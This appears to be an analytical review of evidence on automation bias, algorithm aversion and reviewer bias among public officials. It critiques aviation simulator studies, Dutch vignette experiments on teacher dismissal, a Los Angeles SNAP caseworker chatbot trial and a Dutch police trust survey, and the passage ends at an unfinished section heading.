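# Evidence on automation bias and reviewer bias in public administration

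## What automation bias and reviewer bias mean and how they are measured

Automation bias is undue deference to an automated system. People show it when they follow the system despite contrary evidence or rely on it instead of looking for evidence. Psychologists first studied it in aviation and healthcare. It became a concern in public administration as government offices began giving staff computer-generated scores, predictions or recommendations while leaving the final decision to them. Reviewer bias is an older problem in which the official deciding a case treats people differently according to the group they belong to.

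Most of the officials concerned are what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats, who decide individual cases and have some freedom in how they do so. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, counts judges, police officers, teachers and social workers among them. Green explains that they have to follow rules so that everyone is treated alike, but also respond to individual circumstances that the rules may not cover. The freedom to respond to those circumstances is called discretion. A caseworker can use it to accept a late form from someone who was in hospital, but can also misuse it by accepting late forms only from people they like.

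Agencies adopt algorithms partly to make decisions more consistent, but in high-stakes work they seldom let the algorithm decide alone. Usually the system gives algorithmic advice, such as an estimate of how likely a claim is to be fraudulent, and the official either accepts it or overrides it by making a different decision. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, point out that the official is normally still responsible for the outcome but has no say in whether the office uses the system. Managers also tend to expect faster work once the system is in place, so the official has less time per case and must also check the advice.

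### Why the law relies on the official

Whether a person really makes the decision matters a lot in European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". If a caseworker really decides to refuse a benefit, the refusal normally falls outside that wording, even if the caseworker saw an automated score. The EU is revising the GDPR, but perhaps not this article. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, reported that a proposal to weaken Article 22 had disappeared from a draft by the member states. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks with the European Parliament have to wait until the Parliament has a position too, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy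 concerns*. The existing article remains in force for now.

The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, uses "automation bias" to mean users' tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output. It requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them keep this tendency in mind and reject or reverse any result. A benefit system can count as high-risk even if it only advises. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance gives the example of a system that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit.

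None of this binds benefit offices yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, Article 14 applies to such systems from 2 December 2027. Systems for public authorities that are already in use before then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly in the meantime.

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and similar texts that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that such oversight works. Green read the research as showing that people mostly cannot oversee algorithms reliably. If that is right, requiring oversight can do harm, because an agency can use the human check to justify buying a bad algorithm, and a junior employee takes the blame when the algorithm errs.

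### The cockpit experiments

The classic measurement of automation bias comes from *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people's error rates on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, in *Automation*, describes in more detail an experiment with the same design and error rates.

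Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. While tracking a moving target with a joystick, they had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into the red. There were 100 of these events. Half the students had only the instruments, and the other half also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told the second group that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and map were always right. They made the aid fail on 12 events. On six, it gave no prompt when the instruments showed that a response was needed, and on the other six, it prompted a response that the instruments contradicted.

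The silent events measured errors of omission, in which a person fails to notice a problem because the automated system did not detect it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The false prompts measured errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary information. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six prompts (65%), and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

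According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided students outperformed the aided ones. That is true of the silent events, but over all 100 events the aided students did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, according to figures in Skitka's NASA report. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, an aid that was wrong on a fifth of events would have been no help overall, assuming students trusted it just as much, which they might not have. So people can show strong automation bias and still make better decisions overall with an aid. Much depends on how often the algorithm is wrong and who is harmed when it is.

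The students followed the aid even though they underrated it. On average, they guessed that its directives were correct 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%, so excessive trust does not explain these errors very well. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) also described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with pilots rather than undergraduates. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that such a warning was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire.

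A follow-up experiment in the NASA report tested whether the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 is meant to promote reduces errors. Skitka gave 144 students different kinds of training. Those who learned about automation bias and how to guard against it followed 2.59 of six false prompts on average, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they made no fewer errors of omission. Neither an on-screen reminder to verify each instruction nor a second crew member affected either kind of error. This was one laboratory study with students, but it suggests that awareness gives partial protection against following bad recommendations and little against missing problems the system doesn't flag.

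Both errors can occur in a public office. A caseworker makes an error of commission by stopping a payment because the system flagged it, even though payslips in the file explain the discrepancy. A child protection worker makes an error of omission by not acting on a teacher's report of bruises because the family's risk score is low. Errors of omission are harder to find afterwards because there may be no decision on file to examine.

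### Aversion, selective adherence and what counts as bias

Officials can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting algorithmic advice that it would have been better to follow. Adensamer and colleagues cite research in criminal justice and web journalism in which managers praised their new systems while employees avoided using them as much as they could. This was algorithm aversion only if the systems gave good advice. For the same reason, an override rate alone can't show whether officials rely on an algorithm too much or too little. Officials who override 5% of recommendations may be deferring blindly or may have an excellent algorithm, and researchers need independent evidence of the right answers to tell which.

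Errors of commission are also hard to measure against an unaided group, because people who receive no prompts cannot follow a false one. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and instead tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than they follow a human expert when similar evidence contradicts both. This is a stricter test than the one in the cockpit studies. An office whose staff rubber-stamp advice from an algorithm and from a colleague equally often would show no automation bias on this test. Claimants are no better off for that, but it matters for the remedy, because replacing the algorithm with a human adviser would not reduce the rubber-stamping.

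Confirmation bias is the tendency to give more weight to information that agrees with what one already thinks. Selective adherence is a form of it in which officials follow advice more often when it fits a stereotype about the person being judged. Suppose caseworkers act on 80% of high fraud scores when the claimant belongs to a minority stereotyped as cheats, and on 60% of identical scores for everyone else. The investigations would then be biased even if the scores were not. Automation bias alone would not produce this gap, because an official who defers to the computer does so whoever the claimant is. A study that measures only how often officials agree with the algorithm overall would miss the gap.

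### Stereotype bias and affinity bias

Officials can treat groups unequally without any algorithm, and they can do it in two ways that are easy to confuse. Stereotype bias is worse treatment of one group by reviewers in general, whatever group the reviewer belongs to. Affinity bias is better treatment of people who share the reviewer's own group. To separate them one has to know the group of the reviewer as well as that of the claimant. Here are some invented approval rates:

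| | Claimants from group A | Claimants from group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers from group A** | 62% | 50% |
| **Reviewers from group B** | 58% | 52% |

Both sets of reviewers approve group A's claims more often than group B's. The gap is 12 percentage points among A reviewers and 6 among B reviewers, or 9 on average. If the two groups' claims are equally strong, those 9 points are stereotype bias against group B. If B's claims are weaker, some or all of the gap may be justified. The table doesn't show how strong each group's claims are.

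Affinity bias appears when one reads down the columns. Claimants from group A do 4 points better with a reviewer from their own group, and claimants from group B do 2 points better with one from theirs. The match effect is the average of the two. Writing $p(r,c)$ for the approval rate when a reviewer from group $r$ decides the claim of someone from group $c$,

$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(A,A) - p(B,A) + p(B,B) - p(A,B)\right]$$

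which here gives ½ × (62 − 58 + 52 − 50) = 3 percentage points. Out of every 1,000 claimants moved from a reviewer of the other group to one of their own, with equal numbers from A and B, about 30 more would win.

Averaging cancels general differences between the groups of reviewers and between the groups of claimants, because each group enters the formula once with a plus and once with a minus. If B reviewers were 5 points more generous to everybody, their row would read 63% and 57%. Claimants from group A would seem to do 1 point worse with reviewers from their own group, and claimants from group B 7 points better. That would look like favouritism by B reviewers only, yet $m$ would still be 3. The effect of weaker claims from group B also cancels, provided they lower both figures in the column equally.

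The formula requires reviewers from both groups to receive comparable cases. If managers send the hardest claims from group B to B reviewers, perhaps because of language, $m$ will be too low. The formula also cannot distinguish leniency toward one's own group from harshness toward the other. In an office staffed entirely by group A, an observer would see only the 12-point gap and could not tell that 9 points are common to all reviewers and 3 come from affinity. Many studies of discrimination by officials have the same problem because they record the claimant's group but not the reviewer's.

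### Percentage points, odds ratios and base rates

Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. A rise from 50% to 60% is an increase of 10 percentage points, but also an increase of 20%. Many studies report odds ratios instead. The odds of approval are the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 60% chance is odds of 1.5. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another, and a value of 1 means no difference.

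To turn an odds ratio into percentage points one needs the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in the comparison group. With base rate $p_0$ and odds ratio $R$, the rate in the other group is

$$p_1 = \frac{R\,p_0}{1 - p_0 + R\,p_0}$$

How much an odds ratio changes a probability depends on the base rate. With an odds ratio of 1.5, the formula turns a base rate of 50% into 60% (0.75 / 1.25), an increase of 10 points. It turns a base rate of 8.6% into about 12.4% (0.129 / 1.043), an increase of 3.8 points. At a base rate of 90%, the increase is only about 3 points because the probability cannot exceed 100%. An odds ratio of 1.5 does not mean "50% more likely" in any of these cases. For example, 12.4% is 44% higher than 8.6%, and 60% is 20% higher than 50%.

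The 4-point advantage of A claimants with A reviewers in the table, 62% against 58%, converts to an odds ratio of about 1.18. The same odds ratio represents a different number of people in a programme that rejects nearly everyone than in one that approves half its applicants.

### Where the evidence comes from

A vignette experiment is a survey in which people decide invented cases whose details the researcher varies at random. It can show that a particular detail changes their answers, but nobody's income is at stake. In an audit experiment, researchers send real offices matched requests that differ only in a cue such as the sender's name. This can detect unequal treatment by officials who do not know they are being tested, but usually only in how they answer enquiries, not in whether they grant money. In as-if random assignment, an office routine such as a booking queue allots cases to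 officials without regard to the case. This can show how much the reviewer affects real decisions, and it can also reveal a match effect if the records give the groups of both the reviewer and the person whose case it is. An official inquiry into a benefit scandal can establish what staff saw on their screens, what managers told them and what happened to the claimants, but it has no comparison group and generally begins because something has gone wrong.

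## The three Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested automation bias and selective adherence together, in the kind of decision that public bodies make about people. They ran three vignette experiments in the Netherlands, two with citizens and one with civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm significantly more often than they followed human experts in any of the experiments. The citizens showed some sign of a stereotype effect, but the difference was in the opposite direction among the civil servants.

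### The task

The idea came from the case of Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher in Washington, D.C. People who had watched her teach thought well of her, but the school district dismissed her in 2011 because of her low score on a formula that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results.

In the Dutch version, respondents had to decide for a school board which of three teachers to let go. For each teacher, they saw a score from 1 to 10 that predicted performance and a written evaluation. The two conflicted, so following the scores meant letting go a teacher whom the written evidence supported. A random half of the respondents read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that human experts had. Both halves read that the predictions were 95% accurate. Respondents who let the lowest-scored teacher go counted as following the advice.

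The researchers had three hypotheses:

1. People follow an algorithm more often than they follow human experts when similar evidence contradicts both (automation bias).
2. People follow a low score more often when the teacher belongs to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority (selective adherence).
3. This stereotype effect is stronger when the advice comes from an algorithm.

Research on American criminal justice gave the second hypothesis some support. Ben Green and Yiling Chen's online experiments and Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky judges suggested that risk scores affect black and white defendants differently. The third is plausible because a computer's score can make a biased choice look neutral. A board member who would hesitate to dismiss a minority teacher on a colleague's word might feel safer citing a score.

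### The algorithm against the experts

Study 1 tested only the first hypothesis. Of the 605 citizens who took part, about 70 followed the advice they received, including 11.5% of those with algorithmic advice and 11.9% of those with expert advice.

With roughly 300 people in each half, chance could easily shift the difference by 5 percentage points either way. The true difference could therefore be from about 5.5 points in favour of the experts to about 4.7 points in favour of the algorithm. This rules out a strong preference for algorithms in this task, but not a modest one. Study 2, with 904 citizens, again found no significant difference between the two sources.

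In Study 3, 1,345 civil servants faced the same problem. 4.8% followed the algorithm, while 8.6% followed the experts. If the two groups were about equal in size, the odds ratio is 0.54, and a gap this large would occur in only about one in 200 such studies if there were no real difference. The civil servants gave the algorithm less weight than the experts, the opposite of the first hypothesis.

This was not necessarily algorithm aversion, because the vignette has no correct answer. Following the score was not necessarily a mistake either, since someone who took the claim of 95% accuracy literally could have had good reason to do so. If a score really identifies the weakest teacher 95% of the time, a board member should go against it only if the written evaluation is at least as reliable, and few written evaluations of teachers are that good. Most respondents evidently did not take the figure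 literally, or found the written evidence more persuasive for some other reason.

This matters less for the comparison between the algorithm and the experts. Both came with the same claimed accuracy and contradicting evidence, so any difference between them must be due to the source or to chance. But it means that the 11.5%, unlike the figures from the cockpit experiment, is not an error rate.

The Dutch experiments also lacked a group without advice, so the results don't show whether the scores influenced anybody. Perhaps 11% of respondents would have dismissed the same teacher on the written evaluations alone, out of carelessness or because they read them differently, in which case the scores had almost no effect. Or perhaps nobody would have, and the scores changed the decision of every respondent who followed them. Respondents were clearly using the written evaluations, because people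 choosing at random would have picked the lowest-scored teacher a third of the time.

### Why so few people followed the advice

Students in the cockpit experiment followed 65% of the false prompts, more than five times the rate at which Dutch citizens followed the algorithm in study 1. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but some of the differences suggest what the vignette may have missed.

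One difference is that the Dutch respondents had the contrary evidence, a written evaluation, in front of them together with the score, whereas the students had to look away from a moving target to check a gauge. A caseworker with a fraud flag on the screen may have to open a 60-page file to find the payslip that explains it. If caseworkers under time pressure don't open the file, the result is automation bias of a kind that this experiment could not detect.

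The story may also have shown respondents which answer was expected. A low score for a teacher with a good written evaluation looks like a warning about blind faith in numbers, which is what the Wysocki case became. Respondents who saw it that way would have rejected the score to show good judgment, whether it came from an algorithm or from experts. That would lower the share who followed the score in both groups and leave less room for a difference between them. When only 12% follow the experts, a difference of a few percentage points is large in relative terms, but it reflects the choices of few people, so the estimate is noisy.

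Each respondent also made only one decision, with an unfamiliar system. Officials who use a system every day can get used to it being right, as the students may have done over 100 events. For this reason, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc accept that it is too early to dismiss automation bias, and think it could become more common as officials grow accustomed to algorithms.

Officials could also come to rely on an algorithm less over time, since people often lose confidence in one after seeing it fail. Much may depend on whether they find out about the failures. A pilot soon learns that a fire warning was false, but a caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim may never hear of it if the claimant does not appeal. A school board never sees how the teacher it dismissed would have done the next year. Such officials might come to trust a bad system because nothing contradicts it. A vignette with one decision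 can't test whether trust changes in these ways.

### The Moroccan-Dutch teacher

Studies 2 and 3 also varied the name of the lowest-scored teacher. Some respondents saw a Dutch name and others saw a name that marked the teacher as Moroccan-Dutch, a minority that faces negative stereotypes in the Netherlands. For this test, the researchers kept only respondents of Dutch descent, which left 792 of the 904 citizens in study 2.

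Among those citizens, 8.6% followed the advice when the teacher had a Dutch name and 12.3% did when the name was Moroccan-Dutch, a gap of 3.7 percentage points. The odds ratio was 1.50, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.95 to 2.40. If equal numbers saw each name, about 34 people dismissed the teacher with the Dutch name and about 49 dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan-Dutch name, so the finding depends on a difference of about 15 people.

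Whether this counts as statistically significant depends on the test. The two-sided p-value was .083, so if the name made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. Researchers usually want less than 5%. The one-sided p-value, which counts only gaps in the predicted direction, was .042. A one-sided test is defensible because the hypothesis predicted a direction, but it commits the researcher to treating a gap in the opposite direction, however large, as only a failure of the hypothesis.

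Study 2 was also small for an effect of this size. If the true rates were 8.6% and 12.3%, an experiment with 792 people would reach two-sided significance only about 40% of the time. Reaching it 80% of the time would take more than 2,100 people. The study's weak result is therefore poor evidence either for or against selective adherence.

The results by source of advice are harder to reconcile with the usual description of the finding. The gap between the two names was 1.0 percentage point when the advice came from an algorithm and 6.7 points when it came from human experts. With about 200 people in each of the four groups, these gaps correspond to roughly 2 and 13 people. Almost all of the apparent stereotype effect therefore came from people who received advice from human experts.

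The third hypothesis predicted the opposite pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc correctly report that the difference between the two gaps (the interaction) was not statistically significant, but this doesn't establish that the effect is the same for algorithmic and expert advice. By a rough calculation, the gap under algorithmic advice could be anything from 5 points against the Dutch name to 7 points against the Moroccan-Dutch one. The study's evidence for selective adherence comes from pooling algorithmic and human expert advice, and it can't show that people adhere selectively to algorithms in particular.

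Among the civil servants in study 3, the gap reversed. They followed the advice 8.3% of the time when the teacher had a Dutch name and 5.0% when the name was Moroccan-Dutch. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc write that they "do not find patterns of selective adherence" in this study, which understates the result. If about 600 or more civil servants saw each name, a two-sided test of the reversal gives a p-value of about .02, which is stronger evidence than study 2 provided for the original effect.

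| Comparison | Share who followed the advice | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: algorithm against experts | 11.5% against 11.9% | 0.96 | 0.59–1.58 |
| Study 3: algorithm against experts | 4.8% against 8.6% | 0.54 | 0.34–0.84 |
| Study 2: Moroccan-Dutch against Dutch name | 12.3% against 8.6% | 1.50 | 0.95–2.40 |
| Study 3: Moroccan-Dutch against Dutch name | 5.0% against 8.3% | 0.58 | 0.37–0.92 |

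The odds ratios and intervals for studies 1 and 3 are approximations calculated from the percentages, assuming groups of about equal size. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

A precision-weighted average of the two odds ratios for the teacher's name is about 0.94, with an interval from roughly 0.7 to 1.3. Together, the two studies show no general tendency to follow low scores more readily for Moroccan-Dutch teachers. But the average may not mean much, because if the name had the same effect in both studies, chance would produce results this far apart only about once in 200 times. More likely, something about the respondents or the timing changed the answers.

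### Why the civil servants answered differently

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc mainly attribute the change to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from migrant families. Study 3 took place shortly after the scandal, which they suggest had made civil servants more aware of discrimination and of bias in algorithms. They also consider civil servants' professional training and social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

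The scandal explains more of the data than training does, because it could account both for the civil servants' reluctance to follow the algorithm and for their caution about dismissing a Moroccan-Dutch teacher. But it would do so through awareness of discrimination in general as well as distrust of algorithms. In study 2, the teacher's name made hardly any difference when the advice came from an algorithm, so there was little selective adherence to algorithms for new awareness to remove. The gap that disappeared between studies 2 and 3 was mostly in responses to advice from human experts.

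Looking separately at civil servants who were unfamiliar with the government's use of algorithms would be a weak test of the scandal explanation. If awareness of algorithmic bias caused the reversal, this group should answer more like the citizens in study 2. But someone can know that the tax authority discriminated against migrant families without knowing that an algorithm was involved. Also, fewer than 7% of the civil servants followed any advice, so a subgroup of 400 would contain only about 27 people who did, far too few to compare two names precisely.

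Training explains the results less well. If it teaches people to read the whole file before deciding, it could explain why civil servants followed both kinds of advice less often than citizens did. It could also explain why a stereotype effect disappeared. But training in equal treatment should lead to equal rates for the two names, and the civil servants were more lenient toward the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. Training also doesn't obviously explain why they trusted experts more than an algorithm with the same claimed accuracy.

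Social desirability predicts a reversal, because respondents anxious not to look prejudiced may overcorrect. This could happen even though each respondent saw only one version of the low-scored teacher. To a Dutch civil servant who had just read months of news about discrimination, a Moroccan-Dutch name next to a low score would have been a strong hint about the survey's purpose. The same respondents might also have thought it looked bad to side with an algorithm.

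The vignette can't show whether the scandal changed how civil servants decide or only how they answer surveys, because their answers would be the same in both cases. If it changed how they decide, publicity about past discrimination may be a useful safeguard, at least for a while. If it changed only their survey answers, their decisions about real people might be as biased as before.

Apart from the scandal, the two studies differed in their participants. Study 2 questioned citizens and study 3 questioned civil servants, who probably differ from the public in education, politics and experience of official decisions. The civil servants might have answered the same way before the scandal. To find out, researchers would have to give the vignette to both groups at the same time, and preferably again some years later, when memories of the scandal have faded.

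The researchers present the scandal both as a real-life illustration of selective adherence and as the reason it did not appear in study 3. Both could be true, since officials may have followed biased advice before the scandal and learned from it. But an explanation proposed after the result needs its own test. Without one, the theory is too hard to disprove, because a gap among the civil servants would have confirmed it and the researchers can attribute the lack of a gap to the scandal.

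### Selective adherence or plain discrimination

Even a large and consistent difference in results between the two names would not have established selective adherence, because the researchers changed only the name of the teacher with the lowest score. A respondent prejudiced against Moroccan-Dutch teachers might have dismissed that teacher whatever the score, and the researchers would have counted this as following the advice.

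The missing group without advice is the source of this problem too. Here are two invented sets of results, showing how often respondents let the same teacher go:

| | No score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain discrimination, Dutch name** | 8% | 8% |
| **Plain discrimination, Moroccan-Dutch name** | 12% | 12% |
| **Selective adherence, Dutch name** | 3% | 8% |
| **Selective adherence, Moroccan-Dutch name** | 3% | 12% |

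In the first two rows, the score has no effect, and respondents discriminate against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. In the last two rows, they treat the teachers equally unless the score is low, which hurts the Moroccan-Dutch teacher more. The Dutch experiments measured only the right-hand column, which is the same in both cases.

Selective adherence is the part of the gap that the advice adds. Writing $d(n,s)$ for the share of respondents who dismiss a teacher with name $n$ (M for Moroccan-Dutch, D for Dutch) when the score is $s$,

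$$S = \left[d(M,\text{low}) - d(D,\text{low})\right] - \left[d(M,\text{none}) - d(D,\text{none})\right]$$

In the first pair of rows, $S$ is (12 − 8) − (12 − 8) = 0 percentage points. In the second pair, it is (12 − 8) − (3 − 3) = 4 points. Study 2 estimated the first bracketed difference at 3.7 points but provided no information on the second.

Giving a Moroccan-Dutch name to a teacher with a high score wouldn't solve this by itself. Someone who adheres selectively would trust the high score less because it contradicts the stereotype, and so would dismiss that teacher more often than a teacher with a Dutch name and the same score. But someone who discriminates regardless of the advice would also dismiss that teacher more often. Only a comparison with decisions made without a score shows how much the advice contributes.

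The two explanations call for different remedies. If officials discriminate regardless of the advice, withdrawing the algorithm will not help, and it might do harm if the scores are fairer than the officials. If officials rely on low scores selectively, the scores make discrimination worse, and an agency could help by hiding the claimant's name or by withholding the score until the official has made a first judgment.

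The reversal in study 3 is equally ambiguous. Civil servants may have discounted a low score because they suspected it was biased against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, or they may have been reluctant to dismiss a minority teacher on any grounds.

### What the name test leaves out about affinity

Limiting the test to respondents of Dutch descent made sense for studying a stereotype that the majority holds about a minority. But because every reviewer in the analysis belonged to the same group, the study can't measure affinity bias.

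The 3.7-point gap in study 2 could be entirely due to stereotype bias if reviewers of Moroccan descent would have shown the same gap. If they would instead have favoured the Moroccan-Dutch teacher by 3.7 points, the gap would be entirely due to affinity bias.

Including the 112 respondents whom the researchers left out would hardly help. They were of other than Dutch descent, but not necessarily Moroccan-Dutch, and there were only about 56 for each name. At the follow rates in study 2, about six people in each group would have followed the advice, so chance alone could produce a gap of about 10 percentage points in either direction.

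### Citations and replications

The first two experiments found no significant difference between responses to algorithmic and expert advice, and the civil servants in the third followed the algorithm less than the experts. The study is therefore not proof of automation bias in government, though writers sometimes cite it as such, perhaps because the term appears in its subtitle. It supports the narrower claim that Dutch respondents did not prefer algorithmic advice to equivalent expert advice in a one-off decision with the contrary evidence in front of them. It does not prove that officials do not defer to algorithms, because it did not measure how often they accept bad advice in their work.

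Accounts of the selective adherence result also tend to omit study 3. VU Amsterdam's *How is AI affecting public sector decision makers?*, a page about Busuioc's research at the university, mentions three experiments and describes the result as evidence of greater deference to algorithms when predictions match stereotypes. It leaves out the reversal among civil servants and the lack of evidence for automation bias. Someone who read only that page would conclude that all three experiments supported the finding, but it came from only one, where it was barely significant and the gap under algorithmic advice was one percentage point.

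Much of the replication so far was done within the study itself. The researchers compared the algorithm with experts three times and found no support for automation bias in that narrow sense. They ran the name test twice and got opposite results.

Busuioc and Alon-Barkat proposed a further replication in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, a conference abstract from when the original study was still under review. They planned to tell a random half of the respondents beforehand that they might have to account for their decision. Earlier psychological research suggests that people who expect this think more carefully, which might reduce biased use of advice. The abstract gives no results.

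The plan to test accountability assumes that the earlier survey had already demonstrated selective adherence. Even if accountability completely removed a gap as small as the 3.7 points in study 2, an experiment would need nearly 8,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test. If accountability only halved the gap, the experiment would need more than 30,000. A smaller experiment could easily find no effect of accountability even if there was one.

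A more useful first step would be to add respondents who see no score, which would show whether the advice changes decisions and whether it changes them more for one group. An experiment testing only algorithmic advice would need about 1,200 people in each of four groups, or nearly 5,000 in total, to detect the 4-point effect in the invented figures above. Adding human experts for comparison would require more people. Researchers could use fewer if the contrary evidence were less obvious and more people followed the advice by mistake, provided that this also made the effect larger. Less obvious evidence would also make the task more like a caseworker's job.

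## Other experiments on whether officials defer to algorithms

Unlike the Dutch teacher experiments, an American trial with benefits caseworkers included a group that received no advice. Its questions also had right answers, so the researchers could count the errors that wrong advice caused, and they found many. Experiments with police officers and military cadets seem to show less deference, but they measured it differently.

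### Benefits caseworkers with a chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the American food assistance programme once called food stamps. The caseworkers worked for nonprofits that help people apply, so they advise claimants but do not decide claims. One question was whether an elderly client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The topics came from errors that government eligibility workers make in real cases, and at least two experts checked each answer.

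Thirty-one caseworkers answered alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to every question. The researchers had generated these suggestions beforehand with language models and, for each question, picked the most helpful correct one and the most plausible wrong one. By mixing the two, they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% of the questions right. Those with a chatbot averaged 70%, and even those with the worst chatbots (53–73% accurate) got 57%. But caseworkers did much worse on individual questions when the chatbot's suggestion was wrong. The table covers the 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers.

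| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right with a correct suggestion | Right with a wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy (4)** | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| **Medium (11)** | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| **Hard (20)** | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| **All 35** | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

The last column is a calculation from the other three. It gives the accuracy a chatbot needs before caseworkers do better with it than without it. If they are right at rate $a_0$ alone, $a_c$ with a correct suggestion and $a_w$ with a wrong one, the break-even accuracy is

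$$q = \frac{a_0 - a_w}{a_c - a_w}$$

This assumes that caseworkers react to a suggestion the same way however accurate the chatbot is overall, and they roughly did. On hard questions, almost any chatbot helps, because caseworkers get few of these right on their own and wrong suggestions can't lower their accuracy much. On easy questions, a chatbot has to be right about four times in five to avoid lowering their accuracy. The trial was based on a real chatbot, built by the company Nava, that answered 85% of the study's questions correctly.

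The figures for easy questions are rough because there were only four of them. The researchers also sorted questions by how well the unaided caseworkers had done on them, so luck probably made the 75% slightly too high and the damage look slightly worse than it was.

A caseworker who is right half the time should usually follow a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, even though she will then make some errors that she would have avoided alone. The caseworkers followed the better chatbots too little, and got only 65% of the hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct. The experiment therefore found both automation bias and algorithm aversion, and the caseworkers' main difficulty was telling good suggestions from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04), and they agreed with bad chatbots about as often as with good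 ones. Making them more suspicious of every suggestion would have prevented some errors but caused more, except where the chatbot's accuracy was below the break-even rate.

The researchers asked participants not to use Google or other tools. In an office, a caseworker who doubted a suggestion could look up the rule, so the trial may overstate the damage. It may also understate it, because participants had no queue of clients waiting. The chatbot saved almost no time, as the median question took 37 seconds with it and 38 without. More than a third of participants failed an attention check, but results were similar for those who passed. Job experience made little difference to accuracy.

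Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a summary of the evaluation, reports an average improvement in accuracy of 40%, which is roughly the relative increase from a gain of 21 percentage points on a base of 49%. The evaluation also included a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, during which chatbot use tended to decline.

### Police officers and predicted escape routes

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested whether police officers in the Netherlands trust advice more when it agrees with their professional judgment. The survey went to about 400 officers in four local departments, and 124 completed at least one of three scenarios, about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In total, the officers completed 294 scenarios.

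In each scenario, the officer had to choose one of two places to intercept the suspects. A mock system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted escape routes and recommended one of the places. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place most would favour. For the cash machine robbery, it was the one near the motorway, because such robbers nearly always escape in fast cars. The researchers randomly varied whether the system recommended the favoured place or the other one, and whether it gave a short reason.

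The main outcome was trust, which officers rated on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.3 for advice that agreed with their professional judgment and 4.9 for advice that went against it, a difference of 0.377 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Both averages are above the midpoint of 4, so it is too strong to say that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already thought.

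Selten and his co-authors see this as confirmation bias, but an unbiased officer would also trust the system less after a disagreement. Suppose the officer and the system each pick the right place 70% of the time, independently of each other. They are right 84% of the time when they agree, or 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), but the system is right only half the time when they disagree. Because the scenarios had no right answer, the experiment can't show that officers discount contrary advice too much or that they are safe from automation bias.

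Trust was also only weakly related to officers' choices. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of choosing the recommended place, a barely significant result. At that rate, a difference of 0.377 points in trust would change an even chance of following the advice by about 2 percentage points. Disagreement may have affected choices in other ways, but the main tests did not compare how often officers followed the two kinds of advice. A group that received no recommendation could have shown whether the system changed anyone's choice, but Selten and colleagues dropped it from the analysis because it did not bear on their preregistered hypotheses.

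The short explanations had no significant effect on trust. The estimated effect was a gain of 0.13 points, with an interval from a loss of 0.13 to a gain of 0.40. An effect as large as that of professional judgment is therefore still possible, and the sample is too small to support the article's conclusion that judgment matters far more than explanations. The explanations also contained little that officers didn't already know, such as that robbers often flee by motorway.

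### West Point cadets and the public

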